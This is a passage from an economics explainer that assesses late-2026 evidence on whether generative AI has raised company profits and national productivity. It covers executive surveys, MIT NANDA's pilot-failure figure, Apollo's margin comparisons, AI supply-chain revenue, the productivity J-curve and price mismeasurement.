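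The executives' forecasts of their firms' sales and employment have been accurate, but judging AI's contribution is harder. A manager whose sales per employee rose by 4% cannot easily tell how much of that came from AI, and one who guesses 0.5% may well answer "no impact". If every firm that reported no impact had really gained 0.5%, the average gain so far would be about 0.7% instead of 0.29%. The executives also personally used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

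Executives have reason to sound more confident when investors are listening. Fortune (2026) describes nearly half a million optimistic sentences about AI from companies' calls with investors, and warns that the payoff may disappear into "cheaper, more abundant, less valuable output". The survey is probably a better guide to what executives had seen by January 2026, because they weren't answering it to impress investors. It predates the coding agents and models released later that year.

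### The claim that 95% of AI pilots failed

A much bleaker figure was already famous by then. In July 2025, MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. NANDA is an MIT project that designs ways for AI agents to work together. *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) describes how the claim contributed to a fall in technology shares that August.

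The 95% failure rate comes from a chart about AI tools built for a particular business task. Out of every 100 organisations, 60 had considered such a tool, 20 had piloted one, and five had put one into use successfully. So 80 of the 95 "failures" had never run a pilot. Of the 20 organisations that had, 15 failed, or 75%.

General-purpose chatbots did much better, with nearly 40% of organisations reporting they had deployed one. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) calls that a decent result and criticises the chart for not giving its sample sizes. MIT NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, according to PPC Land. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations, it represents two or three of them.

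MIT NANDA counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit, and nobody checked those claims against the companies' accounts. BigDATAwire objects that this definition treats a modest benefit as no benefit. The definition also leaves out employees' use of their own chatbot subscriptions. MIT NANDA found such use at more than 90% of the companies it surveyed, although only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions.

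The project also had an interest in the result, because its report recommends NANDA's own technology as part of the solution. Kahn found no sign that this skewed the findings. He also notes that the consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. Companies run pilots partly to find out cheaply which ideas don't work, so a 75% failure rate, even if accurate, would not show that AI was a bad investment.

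### Profits outside the technology industry

On 24 October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, made a similar claim with better data. He wrote in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had "delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report on the note, also quotes him as seeing no signs that AI was raising productivity growth.

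Slok compared the "Magnificent Seven", technology giants such as Microsoft and Nvidia, with the other 493 large American companies in the S&P 500 share index. Profit margins and revenue per worker after inflation were rising at the seven and flat at the rest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Earlier figures from Slok, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, show the seven companies' margins growing from about 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while the others' stayed near 10%.

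This comparison does not separate companies that use AI heavily from those that hardly use it, and many other things affect margins. Slok (2026) observed in an earlier note, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, that health care companies' margins had halved since 2015, but much of that period came before ChatGPT. If AI had added half a percentage point to those margins, the effect would not be visible in such a chart.

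Most companies also spend too little on AI for it to affect their margins noticeably. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* cites Ramp's finding that the median company's spending reached $12 per worker per month in July, up from $5 at the start of the year. At a company with revenue of $500,000 and profit of $50,000 per worker, that comes to $144 per worker a year. If every dollar spent on AI brings in three, profit rises by $288 per worker, and the margin goes from 10% to 10.05%. That would be an excellent return, but the change in margin would be too small to see in Slok's charts. His data therefore make it unlikely that AI has already transformed profits at ordinary companies, but they can't establish that the payoff is zero.

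Profit margins also miss gains that companies pass on to customers. The veterinary software firm's product became 40% more valuable, but competition cut the firm's revenue by 30%. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large benefits to households from online shopping and fast internet connections. Retailers' profits would have been a poor guide to those benefits. Revenue per worker has the same weakness if Slok adjusted it for general inflation, because a company that halves its prices and sells the same amount will appear half as productive.

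This objection has limits, because companies that cut costs before their rivals can usually keep the savings as profit for a while. If AI had brought large savings, some early adopters should by now have unusually high margins. PYMNTS reports that Goldman Sachs found AI spending was not yet raising adopters' earnings, though the bank expected that the benefits might take several more quarters to appear. If companies everywhere were passing large savings on to customers, prices should be falling or quality rising, and national statisticians should be recording more output per hour.

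The Magnificent Seven's high profits are not good evidence that using AI is profitable. Several of them sell chips, cloud computing or AI models, so their profits come partly from other companies' spending on AI. Accounting rules also make profits look higher early in the boom, because a chip maker records the whole sale at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years.

### What AI companies' revenue shows

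In mid-2025, OpenAI took in $1 billion in a single month for the first time, according to Kahn. MIT NANDA puts business spending on generative AI at $30–40 billion. Spending on this scale suggests that buyers find at least some use for AI.

But revenue shows only what buyers expected AI to be worth when they paid. Companies can also buy AI that they don't need, as when employees waste tokens to meet targets. A renewal is better evidence than a first purchase, because by then the buyer has tried the product. Lichtenberg reports Slok's view that venture-backed start-ups are spending more and more on AI, while mainstream companies are pulling back and treating it as a cost. If so, some of AI companies' revenue depends on investors' hopes for those start-ups.

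AI is a cost to the business that buys it until it helps that business earn or save more. If the veterinary software firm pays $6,000 a year for a coding agent, the AI company's sales rise by $6,000, but the firm's contribution to GDP falls by the same amount because the agent is one of its purchases. Total GDP rises only if the firm uses the agent to produce more. A pet owner's $20 chatbot subscription counts towards GDP at once because she is the final customer.

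Adding up the revenue of companies in the AI supply chain also counts the same money several times. Suppose a clinic pays $100 for an AI app. The app's maker pays $60 of that to a model developer, which pays $40 to a cloud company, which spends $25 on chips. The four suppliers report a total of $225 in revenue, but the clinic spent only $100. Apollo warned in August that the suppliers' profits therefore depend on whether customers like the clinic eventually get a return, and that investors can cover the gap "for a while, but not indefinitely".

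### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

American labour productivity rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, puts 2025 GDP growth at 2.2% and employment growth at 0.1%, which implies that output per worker rose by about 2%. That is close to the average since the Second World War, faster than the roughly 1.5% a year of the 15 years before the pandemic, and slower than the roughly 3% of the internet boom around 2000.

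Productivity grew much faster in the most recent quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.6% between July and September 2026, though only 0.3% in manufacturing. At the 3.6% rate, output per hour rose by about 0.9% in three months. Such figures are revised as more data arrive. The Bureau first estimated the second quarter's growth at 1.4%, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) gives it as 2.1%. That revision of 0.7 percentage points is about seven times as large as the 0.1% a year that executives attributed to AI.

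To work out where productivity growth comes from, economists subtract the effects of better equipment and more skilled workers. The rest is growth in total factor productivity. If output per hour grows by 2.1%, with equipment accounting for 0.9 percentage points and skills for 0.2, the remaining one point covers everything else, including new technology, better management and the business cycle.

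The business cycle affects measured productivity because people can work harder without working longer. If the veterinary software firm gets 20% more calls in a good year, the same five people answer them and their measured productivity rises. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco tries to remove this effect from total factor productivity, and Slok used its adjusted measure when he concluded that AI had not raised productivity growth. That measure could miss some of AI's contribution because it excludes growth from added equipment, which includes software and data centres.

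AI has clearly affected the economy through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He found that building them had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment is imported. Buying a $100 server from Taiwan adds $100 to investment but also $100 to imports, which statisticians subtract when calculating GDP. Rising share prices also made people richer and more willing to spend. Together, the two effects raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

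These figures imply that the boom raised output per worker by about 0.3% even if no worker became better at their job, since GDP rose by more than employment did. Part of that may come from longer hours. Furman stresses that this is only one model, but Lichtenberg reports a similar estimate for share prices from Goldman Sachs, which thinks AI-related gains added spending worth 0.25% of GDP over the past year. Furman believes that a small increase in productivity from using AI is beginning, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

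Hiring may be weak because AI has let firms manage with fewer people, but firms nervous about the economy may also have put off hiring and asked existing staff to do more. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, points out that employment outside manufacturing is now growing more slowly in industries where more firms use AI. This fits the AI explanation, though some of those industries may have been shrinking after overhiring during the pandemic.

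Hatzius expects the boost from AI spending and share prices to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. If productivity growth stays high after the boost fades, that would make it more likely that the growth comes from AI changing how people work.

### The productivity J-curve

In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a reason why a valuable technology can make productivity look worse at first. Firms have to spend time on training, redesigning jobs and moving data before they can use the technology well. Statisticians count those hours as work but mostly don't count the resulting know-how as output. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping at first and then rising once the know-how increases output.

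Suppose the veterinary software firm reorganises all its work around AI. Its staff work a total of 10,000 hours every year. In the last column, an hour of reorganising is valued the same as an hour of ordinary work.

| | Hours spent reorganising | Sales at constant prices | Measured output per hour | Output per hour, counting know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | $600,000 | $60.00 | $60 |
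| Year 1 | 1,500 | $510,000 | $51.00 | $60 |
| Year 2 | 500 | $608,000 | $60.80 | $64 |
| Year 3 | 0 | $720,000 | $72.00 | $72 |

After two years the firm has sold $82,000 less than if it had changed nothing, and its owner might reasonably conclude that AI was a mistake. By the end of the third year it has sold $38,000 more than if it had changed nothing. The $72 in the third year slightly overstates the technology's contribution, because some of it is a return on the 2,000 hours the firm invested earlier.

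Early adopters in McElheran's Census data showed the same dip and later rise, which is evidence that this happens in real firms. But they used an earlier kind of industrial AI, which often has to be fitted to physical machinery. A chatbot needs no new machinery, so the dip could be shorter. The firms also chose whether to adopt AI, and those that expected the largest gains may have adopted it first.

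The productivity gains from large computer systems were also slow to appear. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026), who founded a company that sells AI to businesses, estimates that computers took 15 years and expects AI to take five to eight. Slok is more doubtful. He wrote in February that there may be a J-curve for AI, but added "Maybe not" (quoted in Fortune (2026)).

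An initial dip is not evidence that a rise will follow, because the first half of a J-curve looks just like failure. The veterinary software firm's first-year accounts would have been the same if it had spent its 1,500 hours on unproductive meetings about AI.

It is unclear whether most firms have entered the dip in the J-curve. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported a tiny average gain from AI and used it only lightly themselves. This suggests that many firms have added a chatbot to their existing way of working instead of reorganising. These firms may still face the costs of reorganising, or they may never choose to do it.

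### Growth hidden by falling prices

Another possibility is that the gains exist but statisticians fail to record them. AI prices are falling so fast that dollar sales are a poor guide to how much AI people use. Ramp found that token prices fell 41% between March and August 2026, a rate of about 72% a year. Today's tokens also come from better models.

One estimate puts "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025. Suppose AI sales start at this level and rise 20% to $300 billion the next year, while the price of a given amount of AI work falls by 70%. Customers are then getting four times as much AI work. If statisticians record a price fall of just 10%, they will report that the quantity grew by only a third.

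This mistake would affect GDP less than one might expect, because businesses buy much of the AI and GDP counts only what they produce with it. If statisticians underestimate how much AI a bank buys, they make the AI industry look less productive and the bank look more productive by the same amount. The error changes total GDP only for AI sold to final buyers, such as consumers. If final buyers purchase a quarter of it, statisticians in a $30 trillion economy would understate growth that year by about 0.3 percentage points, which is worth correcting but too small to conceal a boom.

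Four times as much AI work is also not four times as valuable, because when the price falls, people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing at the old price, such as drafting a tenth version of a birthday message. The veterinary software firm might use four times as many tokens and still sell the same 500 subscriptions.

Larger gains could be missing where AI improves other products or is free. If statisticians don't notice that the appointment software has improved, they leave out the benefit to clinics. If a pet owner asks a free chatbot about her dog's limp and correctly decides to skip a $60 visit to the vet, GDP falls by $60 even though she is better off. Nobody has a reliable total for such gains, which could make AI very valuable to people without improving GDP or any company's accounts.

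### Telling a delay from a lasting limit

Hatzius expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits. Slok thinks ordinary companies may find it hard to make money from cheap intelligence, because "in business, intelligence is mostly judgment". The figures available in December 2026 are compatible with either view, but later figures should fit one better than the other.

| Evidence | If the gains are only delayed | If the limit is lasting | When to look |
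|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' reports | Far fewer than 89% see no effect, and the average gain nears 1.4% | About 89% still see no effect | End of 2028 |
| Firms that reorganised around AI by 2026 | Their output per hour overtakes that of similar firms | It stays level or lower | 2028–29 |
| AI spending outside the technology industry | Companies renew and use AI for more of their work | Companies cut back even as prices fall | 2027–28 |
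| National productivity growth | It stays well above 2% after the investment boom fades | It falls back towards 1.5% | 2030 or later |

The first date comes from the executives' own three-year forecast. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year, so they can check the forecast. The second date allows two to three years for the dip to end. Researchers would need to measure output at constant prices, because otherwise firms that pass their savings on to customers could appear to have failed.

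National productivity figures will take longer to show an effect because they vary so much from year to year. If annual productivity growth typically differs from its long-run average by one percentage point, economists could be fairly confident after one year that AI had added two points a year. They would need about four years to confirm a gain of one point a year, and about 16 to confirm half a point. American executives expect AI to add 2.3% over three years, or about three quarters of a point a year, which would take about seven years to confirm. By 2030, economists should be able to tell from national statistics whether AI has caused a boom, but they might still be unable to detect a gain as large as the one executives expect.

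People who expect a delay should also say when they would change their minds. Messer's five to eight years, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, would end between late 2027 and late 2030. Better models will come out in the meantime, and people will be tempted to restart the count with each one. One way to prevent that is to judge the tools firms had in 2026 by the results at firms that adopted them that year, and to test later tools separately.
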